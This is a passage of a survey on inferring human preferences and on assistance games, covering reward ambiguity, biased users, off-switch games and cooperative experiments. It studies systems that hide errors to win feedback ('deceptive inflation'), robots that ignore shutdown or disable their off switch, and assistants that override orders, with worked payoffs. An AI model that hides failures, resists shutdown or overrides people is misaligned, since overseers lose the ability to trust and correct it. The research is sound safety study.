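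Every possible reward function fits every possible policy, because there is always some planner that would produce that policy from that reward function. Watching the person in new situations doesn't help, because reversing both the rewards and the planner in one explanation gives another that predicts the same behaviour in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how much an assistant can lose through this ignorance. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes it lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose. With two tickets and rewards between −1 and 1, the worst possible loss, compared with choosing the better ticket, is 2. An assistant that tosses a coin loses 1 on average if one ticket is worth 1 and the other −1, and no other way of choosing has a better worst case.

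Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The program for the anti-rational traveller is only a couple of minus signs longer than the program for the rational one, so the two are about equally simple. The other bad explanations, such as the traveller who doesn't care, need programs little longer than a description of what she does, which any explanation has to contain. A realistic account of her tastes, forgetfulness and bad habits needs a longer program, so preferring simplicity makes us less likely to choose it.

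The simplicity results are less rigorous than the rest, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them informal or semi-formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. They argue that this doesn't happen in any reasonable language, but "reasonable" has no settled definition.

They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as a mistake and can't come from observation alone. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Asking the traveller doesn't completely avoid the problem. If she says she misread the fares, this only helps an assistant that already assumes people usually describe their mistakes truthfully.

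If we assume only that people choose what they want more often than what they don't, we can rule out the strangest explanations, such as the traveller being anti-rational. It is much harder to tell a preference for cheap tickets from a habit of buying them, and an assistant is more likely to face that problem.

### When the human model is slightly wrong

Even with sensible assumptions, no human model will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each model can tolerate, again with unlimited data.

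| Assumed human model | What behaviour reveals if the model is right | Errors that leave the ranking of policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | The best policies | None |
| Boltzmann choice model | The ranking of all policies | A wrong beta |
| Maximum causal entropy | The ranking of all policies | A wrong weight on randomness |

A wrong beta multiplies all the learned rewards by the same number, so it doesn't lead to a wrong ranking in the long run. It does affect how confident an assistant is after two or three purchases.

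A person's behaviour can differ more from the Boltzmann model if the assistant only needs to find the best policy. The person just has to be most likely to take the best action in every situation. Suppose a traveller picks the best of three trains 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. A system that assumes the Boltzmann model will correctly identify her favourite, but it will also conclude that the other two trains are equally good, even if she thinks one of them is far worse.

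A wrong discount factor is more serious. Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can produce a reward function nearly unrelated to the true one. This happens because, as the examples of the late train and the cancelling rewards show, two reward functions that match perfectly under one set of assumptions can differ greatly under another. This is worrying because researchers often choose the discount factor more or less arbitrarily.

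They also proved that a tiny change in the person's observed policy can reverse the inferred preferences under any human model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the rewards. The proof shows this only for rewards close to zero. At beta = 1, a traveller for whom the cheap ticket is worth 0.02 more buys it 50.5% of the time, and one with the opposite preference buys it 49.5% of the time. Confusing two such people can matter even if their preferences look weak, because only the product of beta and the reward affects behaviour. Someone who cares a lot but chooses very unreliably looks the same as someone who hardly cares.

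### A worst case and an average case

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one pessimistic theorem and one optimistic one. They measure the error in a human model by its KL divergence from the person's true policy. This is the average, over the actions she takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of her true probability to the model's probability. It is zero when the two policies are identical. They describe her preferences with a list of numbers, the reward parameters, and measure the reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

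The pessimistic theorem covers any problem in which actions vary continuously. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the model's error, one can construct a person for whom the error stays within the limit but the inferred parameters are badly wrong. The squared distance between the inferred and true parameters is more than half the largest possible.

Their example is equivalent to someone setting a dial between 0 and 1. The unknown parameter is close to 0 if she likes low settings and close to 1 if she likes high ones. The program observes a single setting of 1 and infers that she likes high settings. In fact she likes low ones, but she also likes a tiny sliver at the top of the dial, where each setting is about a billion times as likely as the model predicts. The sliver can be so narrow that she almost never chooses a setting in it, so the model describes her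 very well on average, but the one setting the program observed was in the sliver.

Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice. The person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the actions in the data, and those actions may not be typical of her.

The optimistic theorem assumes that the true and assumed policies are both *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, the logarithm of the probability of any action must curve downwards everywhere as the parameters change, by at least some amount c. In that case

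expected squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × (average KL divergence)

This divergence is an average over the situations the person actually encounters, calculated at her true reward. Halving the error in the human model therefore halves the bound on the reward error.

Suppose the only unknown is how much more the traveller values the cheap ticket than the fast one, and this difference lies between −2 and 2. The true difference is 1 and her beta is 1, but the assistant assumes a beta of 0.8. With unlimited purchases it infers a difference of 1.25, so the squared error is about 0.06. The KL divergence is about 0.004 and c is about 0.09, which makes the bound 0.09. If the difference could lie anywhere between −5 and 5, c would be about 0.007 and the bound would rise to 1.2, although the actual error would still be 0.06. The guarantee is weak whenever the possible preferences include some so strong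 that the person would hardly ever choose the other option.

Log-concavity fails if an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises and then becomes attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is the best action if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. If a person moves up, the reward could be in either range, and a slight error in the human model could switch the program's estimate from one range to the other.

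Hong and colleagues also bound the effect of a wrong discount factor. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that no error in the discount factor is safe, because the two analyses allow different sets of reward functions. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including those with large rewards that cancel out. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify a single set of parameters if the human model were right, so their guarantee depends on the designer having already narrowed down what the person might want. The bound can also be so loose that it rules out almost nothing. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.90, it only limits the KL divergence to 1,200.

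Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than this figure suggests. They simulated people who were short-sighted, or who underestimated the role of chance, on three small grids. Reward errors grew steadily with the divergence, without sudden jumps. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The program's estimate of the pad's location steadily improved as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the way people really played.

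In each experiment, however, the program had to infer just one number. Hong and colleagues also merged the ten players into a single policy, so the result does not show how well the method would work for any individual player.

### Known biases, unknown biases and unseen options

A bias can even help an observer who knows about it to infer a person's preferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with a range of biases and measured how well a program could infer their rewards. A perfectly rational traveller always buys the cheap ticket, whether she values it 1 unit or 2 units more than the alternative. A traveller who follows the Boltzmann model with beta = 1 buys it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2, so how often she makes mistakes reveals how strongly she prefers it.

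In one test, a simulated driver merged into traffic with one of four possible reward functions, so two bits would identify the right one. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever her preferences, so the program learned less than 0.01 bits about them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared a lot about speed, so the program learned roughly one bit.

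These gains require the program to know the bias. When Chan and colleagues had it assume the Boltzmann model for people with other biases, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. For example, if a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a large one further away, the program concludes that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias was enough, even at the wrong strength. However, all the people in these tests were simulated, each with a single bias that the experimenters had chosen, whereas real people have several at once.

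A system can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper pack beside it. Suppose a robot starts with a probability of 0.50 that she likes flashy packaging. Because she saw only one pack, her purchase is not evidence either way, and the probability should stay at 0.50. But if the robot assumes she compared both packs, and that the better one is worth 1 more to her, the probability rises to 0.73 at beta = 1. After five such purchases it is above 0.99, even though none of them was evidence that she likes flashy packaging.

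In tests on simulated grids, Freedman and colleagues found that wrong assumptions about which options a person had usually did not affect what the robot then did. The median loss was zero for every type of error they tried. They also proved that such errors cancel out on average when the person would make the same choice from the real options as from those the robot assumes, and the robot is as likely to leave out a real option as to add one the person didn't have.

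A few cases were much worse. In one, the simulated person only considered routes that ended at a marked goal, although she would have done better to stop elsewhere and avoid some lava. The robot assumed that she had considered the safer route and rejected it, so it badly misjudged how much she minded lava.

### People who are still learning

The theorems so far assume that the person's policy is fixed, but people are often still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees a learner's actions but not her rewards.

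They first assume that she is a *no-regret learner*, which means that her average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Her regret is the total reward she would have got by taking the best action every time, minus the total she actually got. This assumption is mild because it doesn't specify how she learns.

An observer can estimate a person's best action by simply assuming it is the last one she took. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an assistant that copies her previous action has a total regret at most 1 more than hers, so the assistant improves as she does.

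The rest of her preferences can remain hidden forever. Suppose a newcomer to a city can take the tram, the bus or a bicycle, and she takes the tram every day. She has no regret whether the tram has reward 1 and the others 0, or all three have the same reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that for any method of inferring rewards, there is some no-regret learner for whom the method's average error never shrinks to zero. An assistant can safely suggest the tram to her, but when the trams aren't running, it has no reliable basis for choosing between the bus and the bicycle.

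An observer can learn more about a person who sometimes chooses worse options, and chooses them less often the worse they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that she follows the Boltzmann model using her current estimates of the rewards, and that those estimates approach the truth. The observer can then estimate the rewards by taking the logarithm of how often she chooses each option, subtracting the average of the logarithms and dividing by beta. If she takes the tram half the time, the bus 30% of the time and the bicycle 20% of the time, then at beta = 1 the rewards are about 0.48, −0.04 and −0.44. The true rewards may all be higher or lower by the same amount.

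The average error shrinks as she keeps travelling, but the guarantee is weaker if there is an option she rarely takes. The observer also has to know beta. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model isn't a realistic account of limited human reasoning, so the result shows what would be enough to recover her preferences, not that people provide it.

### Biased users

Some people do not correct their errors with experience because they misperceive the experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail, such as restaurants where a meal is good or bad. She chooses by *Thompson sampling*, picking each restaurant with the probability she currently assigns to its being the best.

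A user with a *static* bias perceives a good meal as good with probability u and a bad meal as good with probability v, whatever she expected. Suppose u = 0.9 and v = 0.3. A restaurant that is good half the time will seem good to her 60% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6. An unbiased user in a town where that restaurant really is good 60% of the time would have the same impressions, form the same beliefs and make the same choices.

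Biechy and colleagues proved that the two users produce every sequence of choices with the same probability if they start with the same beliefs and the other restaurants' success rates differ in the same way. An observer who sees only their choices can do no better than guess which user is biased. In simulations, the classifiers the team trained to tell the two users apart were right half the time.

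An assistant can still find the best restaurant if u is greater than v, because better restaurants then also seem better to the user. If v is greater, the order reverses. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, a restaurant that is good 90% of the time seems good only 35% of the time, and one that is good half the time seems good 55% of the time. The user comes to favour the worse restaurant, and an assistant that treats her choices as evidence of quality will recommend it.

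A user with confirmation bias is more likely to dismiss a bad meal the more she already believes in the restaurant, so she can get stuck with a poor choice permanently. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 choices. Nobody has yet settled whether watching a user's behaviour is enough to reveal this bias.

Biechy and colleagues proved that an active test can reveal the bias if the user starts out confident enough in one option. The observer makes that option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user abandons it, while a biased user explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the two clearly.

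The same test can be useless for a static bias. If v = 0, both users recognise every forced failure as a failure, so they continue to behave identically. If v = 0.3, the biased user perceives some of the failures as successes, which creates a difference, but Biechy and colleagues have not worked out how large it is.

They do not recommend such a test for real use, because sixteen failures in a row would drive most people away. They also argue that developers should never fabricate outcomes. Instead, they suggest tests with consenting users, low stakes and counter-evidence the user can check.

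### People who see only part of what happened

People who give feedback on an AI system's work may not see everything it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assume that a person's choice between two pieces of work follows the Boltzmann model, based on the average reward she expects from each given what she saw.

Suppose an assistant installs software, and the user sees only the log it produces. She assigns a reward of 5 to a successful installation and −5 to a failed one. From experience, she believes that an installation with an error-free log has succeeded 90% of the time, so her expected reward when she sees such a log is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4. When an installation fails, her feedback therefore reflects a reward of −5 if the assistant shows the error and 4 if it hides it. A system trained on her feedback learns to hide errors,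 even though she is honest and fully rational.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the system makes its work look better than it is. They also describe *overjustification*, in which the system wastes effort showing that it did well, for example by producing a long log that the user would rather not have. They proved that a system trained to look as good as possible to such a person must do at least one of the two if its policy isn't truly the best for her.

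A designer who knows exactly what the user sees and believes can sometimes correct for this. The user's reaction to a clean log reveals only the average reward of 4. That average fits rewards of 5 for a success and −5 for a hidden failure, but it also fits a reward of 4 for each, which would mean that she doesn't mind hidden failures at all. If the designer assumes that a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one, the user's reaction to visible failures reveals how bad she finds hidden ones. Without an assumption that links what she sees to what she doesn't, more feedback of the same sort won't help.

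### How often the bad cases occur

Most of the negative theorems prove that a bad case exists, and none of them estimates how many people it applies to. The simulations cannot estimate this either, because their results depend on the biases and reward functions the researchers chose. For example, Freedman and colleagues' median loss of zero comes from randomly generated sets of options on four grids.

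Measuring the errors in real people is difficult because nobody has direct access to their true reward functions, which is one reason Chan and colleagues give for using simulations. If researchers asked people to report their rewards, they would need a model of human behaviour to interpret the reports, and that model could be wrong in the same way as the one they wanted to test.

The problem goes away when the experimenter sets the goal, as Hong and colleagues did with the landing pad, but people may make different mistakes when they pursue goals of their own.

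## Theory of assistants that are unsure what a person wants

An assistant often has to act before it knows what a person wants, and more data won't always remove the uncertainty. One approach is to have the assistant account for that uncertainty in its decisions. It aims to maximise the person's reward without fully knowing what that reward is, and treats everything she does as evidence about it. Assistance games express this idea mathematically.

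### From hidden goals to a shared game

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, described an assistant that watches someone pursue a hidden goal, such as reaching one folder among many on a computer, and can offer shortcuts. The person in their model has a fixed policy, so she never changes her behaviour to help the assistant understand her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player, who can choose actions partly for what they teach the assistant. Their game is a Markov decision process with four changes:

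- the person and the assistant each have a set of actions, and the next state depends on what both of them do
- there is a reward parameter θ, which stays the same throughout and which only the person can see
- the reward function is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R the assistant's
- both players know the starting probabilities for the first state and for θ

At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. They receive the same reward and try to maximise its discounted total. If θ means the person likes coffee, the assistant is rewarded when she gets coffee, not for drinking it itself.

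When the person's policy is fixed and known, the assistant has a one-player problem called a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is θ, and the assistant uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for θ after each of the person's actions. Because those actions are events with known probabilities, a standard planning method can, in principle, find the assistant's best policy.

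Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a similar reduction works when the person can choose her policy too. They imagined a coordinator who gives both players instructions before the person learns θ. The best instructions depend only on the current state and the assistant's probabilities for θ, so the assistant doesn't need to remember the whole history. The solution describes the best the pair could do together, though they acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow such instructions.

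### Asking, waiting and hedging

Nobody has to program the assistant to ask questions, because asking is an action with an expected reward, like any other. The traveller, for example, is equally likely to be price-minded (the cheap ticket is worth 2 and the fast one 1) or time-minded (the cheap ticket is worth 0 and the fast one 2). If the assistant books without asking, the fast ticket is the better choice, with an expected reward of 1.5.

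The assistant could first ask the traveller whether she would spend two more hours on a train to save £30. Nine in ten travellers answer this question according to their type. After a "yes", the cheap ticket is worth 1.8 on average, and after a "no", the fast one is worth 1.9. The average is 1.85, which is 0.35 more than the assistant can expect without asking. It should ask if the interruption would reduce that value by less than 0.35.

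Once she has bought two cheap tickets, the same question has no value, because the assistant would learn something about her but book the same ticket whatever she answered. Even after a "no", the price hypothesis would have a probability of about 0.81, and the cheap ticket would still be the better choice.

The same reasoning applies to waiting. If she is about to book a similar trip herself, watching her is worth about 0.25 to the assistant at beta = 1, so it should wait if the loss from the delay is smaller than that.

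The assistant can also hedge by booking a flexible ticket, valid on both trains. Suppose this ticket is worth 1.7 to either type of traveller. Booking it is better than booking the fast train without asking. It is also better than asking first if the question reduces the value to the traveller by 0.2, but not if it reduces it by 0.1.

A system that first fits a single reward function and then maximises it would never buy the flexible ticket, because neither type of traveller likes that ticket best. A system that maximises the average of the possible reward functions would buy it, but would have no reason to ask anything once its learning phase is over. An assistance game combines learning and acting in one calculation, so the assistant can do what is useful under every hypothesis and ask only when the answer matters. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that such an assistant can satisfy people's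 preferences better than traditional reward learning does, according to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026).

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would have an incentive to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering one action. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

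Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and only she knows which. If the robot defers to someone who makes the wrong decision a fifth of the time, its expected reward is

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2

The table compares this with the other options, and with a case where the robot is more confident.

| | Good with probability 0.60 | Good with probability 0.95 |
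|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a person who errs a fifth of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

In the first column, the robot should defer to either person. In the second, it should still defer to the faultless person but not to the fallible one, although she is no worse at deciding than before. On average, her vetoes of good actions would reduce the reward by 1.9, while her vetoes of bad ones would prevent a loss of only 0.8. With these rewards, the robot defers to her if the probability that the action is good is between 1/3 and 8/9.

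Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who makes no mistakes, and that it gains if it thinks its action could be either good or bad. The result depends on the robot treating the person's use of the off switch as evidence about what she wants. If it treated a press as a random event, waiting for her decision would never be better than the better of its other two options, acting immediately or switching itself off.

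For a fallible person, they assumed that she follows the Boltzmann choice model and that the robot's estimate of the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best option is then

σ² × (average sensitivity) − |μ| × P(correction)

The sensitivity is how much more likely she is to allow an action when its value rises by one unit. A correction occurs when she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if her corrections were unrelated to the action's value.

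Whether a robot should defer to a person depends on when she makes mistakes as well as how often. Someone who follows the Boltzmann model with beta = 1 makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and would hardly ever misjudge an action worth +10 or −20. The robot should therefore defer to her even when the probability that the action is worth +10 is 0.95. A robot that wrongly assumed she made mistakes one time in five, whatever the stakes, would act without her.

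A designer could try to make a robot defer more by making it less certain about what a person wants than the evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the robot's incentive to defer, but the robot also achieved less for the person, especially when it had many actions to choose from. More deference isn't always better, either. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

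### Objections to relying on uncertainty

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that could choose whether to follow an imperfect person's orders. As the robots learned from her orders, they obeyed less often, until they followed only the orders that were best for her. They argue that this decline in obedience is desirable if the robot's model is right. They proved that the optimal robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that the two behave identically only if the person never errs.

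An assistant can wrongly override a person's order when its model of their preferences leaves out something they care about. Suppose the model includes only fares and journey times, and a traveller who uses a wheelchair orders a train that is slower and more expensive than another because it has step-free access. No preference about fares and times could explain her order, so the assistant treats it as a mistake and books the other train.

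In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models were missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and the person was sometimes worse off than with a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still eventually reached the best possible performance. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also tested a robot that obeyed its first ten orders while checking whether its model could explain each one. If the model failed to explain too many of them, the robot went on obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

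Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that a system which handles only some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has others. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates 2 + 52θ, which gives 2 or 54. The person can only change this robot's estimate of θ, and both values make the risky option look better than the safe one or shutting down, so the robot ignores her order to shut down. In 5% of games, a robot with the error takes the risky option when it is worth −50. This lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5, and the other games add at most 1.9, so she loses on average whatever she does.

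A switch that the robot is hard-wired to obey solves this version of the problem. The person orders the safe option and shuts the robot down if it disobeys. She then gets 1 from working robots and 0 from faulty ones, an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid situations in which the switch works if it can. Designers could instead reward the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes working robots shut down too. If the reward equals what the robot expects from carrying on, the robot is indifferent, so any small benefit from avoiding the switch will lead it to do so.

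Carey accepts that the off-switch theorem is correct for a robot whose prior and reward function contain no errors. But in an emergency, something has probably already gone wrong, so Carey thinks it is safer to depend on one small, verified shutdown mechanism than on every part of the robot's model. I find this hard to answer, since people mostly want an off switch for cases the robot's designers failed to foresee.

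*Human Control* and later work have made the conditions more precise.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistant in an assistance game will follow shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the assistant knows what she has observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent that ranks catastrophe above shutdown because its reward function gives slightly positive values to states that people consider catastrophic and zero to being switched off.

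Another objection, *fully updated deference*, concerns an assistant that expects to learn more later. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Once an assistant has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer. Before then, it may resist being switched off so that it can act on what it learns. In the first column of the table, deferring to the fallible person is worth 3.2. If the robot could disable the switch and then find out from another source whether the action is good, it would expect 6. It therefore gains by disabling the switch if the penalty for doing so is less than 2.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this possibility as a limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information.

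Defenders of the approach can answer that an assistant which has correctly learned what someone wants no longer needs to defer to her. Safety then depends on the assistant learning her preferences correctly, which may not be possible from behaviour alone. Remaining uncertainty doesn't necessarily help, because the assistant gains from deferring only if it could learn something from her reaction. If two reward functions predict the same reaction to every plan, the assistant can remain unsure between them forever and still have no reason to defer.

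Some designs rely less on deference. The assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) infers a person's biases as well as her reward function, and gives her advice but leaves the decisions to her. In simulations it did significantly better than systems that first asked about the reward function and then made the decisions themselves. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes an assistant that increases a person's ability to control her surroundings without inferring her goal. This could help when designers can't list the goals she might have.

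### Whether people teach

To interpret a person's actions, an assistant has to know whether she is just pursuing her goal or trying to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person can benefit from giving up a little in order to teach. In their example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

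If θ is 0.49, she gets 1.02 from making two staples and 1 from making one of each. But a robot that sees two staples infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

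In another simulation, people demonstrated a route on a grid to robots, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robots learned better from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones. On one map, the efficient demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teaching demonstration visited both good areas. These simulations can't show whether real people teach this way.

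*Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) provides evidence of real behaviour from people who used a joystick to share control of a robot arm. When the robot showed them what it had inferred, they changed how they used the joystick. A robot that accounts for this change can infer their goals more accurately. People evidently respond to what a robot seems to have understood, but this falls far short of planning the ideal lesson for it.

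An assistant can misread people by overestimating or underestimating how deliberately they are teaching it. If it assumes that a traveller is a careful teacher, it will take her silence about window seats as a sign that she doesn't care about them, when she may just not have thought to mention them. If someone pushes a robot arm exaggeratedly far from a laptop to show that it should keep away, and the assistant takes the push literally, it will leave a needlessly wide gap every time.

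The person may also still be learning what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies a robot that helps such a person, dropping the assumption that she knows θ from the start.

### How hard the game is to solve

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best help for a person with a hidden goal is *PSPACE-complete*, even if the outcome of every action is certain, so there is almost certainly no efficient method that works in all cases. However, the hard cases in their proof are odd, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help.

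They got a much better result for tasks in which the person is competent, accepts useful help and loses nothing from unhelpful offers. In these tasks, an assistant that looks only one step ahead misses, on average, no more chances to help than the entropy of the goal distribution. With 1,024 equally likely folders, that limit is ten. The limit is easy to explain when the person takes a fixed route to each folder. Whenever the assistant offers the most likely next step and is wrong, it can rule out at least half of the remaining probability.

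Letting the person choose her policy makes the calculation much larger, because the coordinator has to give her an action for every possible θ. With five actions and ten values of θ, there are almost ten million possible instructions at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person knows everything the assistant knows to reduce the computation exponentially, and it still finds the best solution. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses approximate methods to handle much larger games.

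In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for a repeated version of the game. In each round, the person has a preference that the assistant can't see. She acts, the assistant responds, and both get the same reward. Her preference can change between rounds, but the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before the game starts.

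Their algorithms are measured against the best fixed pair of policies chosen with hindsight. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion such pairs, too many to check one by one. But each extra signal that the person can use helps only with preferences that the existing signals serve badly, so the benefits diminish. In the long run, the algorithms guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's result, which is the usual guarantee for problems with diminishing returns. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

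Learning can be slow. Halving the guaranteed limit on the shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning methods, but the person has to follow a particular algorithm, which real people won't do. The guarantee also doesn't cover preferences that change in response to what the assistant does, as someone's taste in music might.

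### Several people

People who share an assistant may have a reason to mislead it. Suppose two flatmates share a heating system that learns from the temperatures they choose and then sets the average. One wants 18 degrees and the other wants 22, so honest choices lead to 20. If the second flatmate chooses 26 while the system is learning, the average becomes 22, which is what she wants.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this problem is hard to avoid. It adapts Gibbard's 1973 theorem about voting to robots that learn from several people's demonstrations. When the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards, and the robot's rule involves no chance, everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if one person decides everything or the robot has just two possible outcomes to choose from. In a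 simulation with two people and a robot using maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a person gained from giving a misleading demonstration when the two wanted different things, but did best by being honest when their tastes were similar.

People have less reason to mislead the system if they have to live with their choices while it learns. The second flatmate, for example, would have to sit in a room at 26 degrees. Fickinger and colleagues considered a robot that gives each person several turns in control, counts her most frequent choice as her vote, and then takes the winning action once. If her favourite is worth 0.6 to her and the next best option 0.4, hiding her favourite means giving up 0.2 on at least half of her turns. The robot's final action can't be worth more than 0.6 to her, so with more than six turns, lying would lose her more than she could gain. A robot that acts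 many times afterwards would need to give people correspondingly more turns.

Even honest people may not reveal enough about their preferences. Fickinger and colleagues proved that a robot that sees only each person's favourite option can keep making bad choices for the group indefinitely.

### When a different ranking helps

An assistant that knows what a person likes can sometimes help her more by ranking options differently than she would. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, November 2025) studies an algorithm that shortlists options for a person, who then picks one. The algorithm and the person can both make random errors in ranking the options, and their true rankings may differ.

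In one example, a driver prefers route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3, but she mixes up the first two 10% of the time, so without help she picks her favourite 90% of the time. An algorithm that shares her ranking shows her only routes 1 and 2, which doesn't help. If the algorithm instead ranks route 3 above route 2, it shows her routes 1 and 3, and she always chooses correctly.

Song and colleagues proved that a person is better off if the algorithm's ranking swaps two of the options she values least, and worse off if it moves her favourite down. If only her favourite has any value to her, the best algorithm puts it first and lists everything else in reverse order. The assistant still has to know which option she likes best, so this does not replace learning her preferences.

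For a whole population, finding the ranking with the highest total benefit is provably NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in all cases. That ranking can follow the majority so closely that other people end up worse off than if they had chosen alone. Adding some randomness to the shortlist can make everyone better off than they would be without the algorithm, because people who want an unfamiliar option get to see it, and the others can usually ignore it.

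## Experiments with partners in cooperative games

In a cooperative game both players get the same score, so the score directly measures how well an assistant works with its partner. The partner can be a person, or a program that plays thousands of games. If an assistant does well with the program but badly with people, the program is a poor model of how people play.

An agent needs an accurate model of the other player more in cooperation than in competition. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, point out that an agent which expects perfect play can only gain from an opponent's mistake, whereas a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one of their examples, the agent makes a move that leads to 8 points if its partner responds perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

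### Agents that play well only with themselves

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which most later experiments also use. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. There are five kitchens:

- Cramped Room, where the cooks easily bump into each other
- Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook is better placed for different jobs
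- Coordination Ring, a narrow loop where the cooks have to agree on a direction
- Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the cooks and neither can make soup alone
- Counter Circuit, where passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them round

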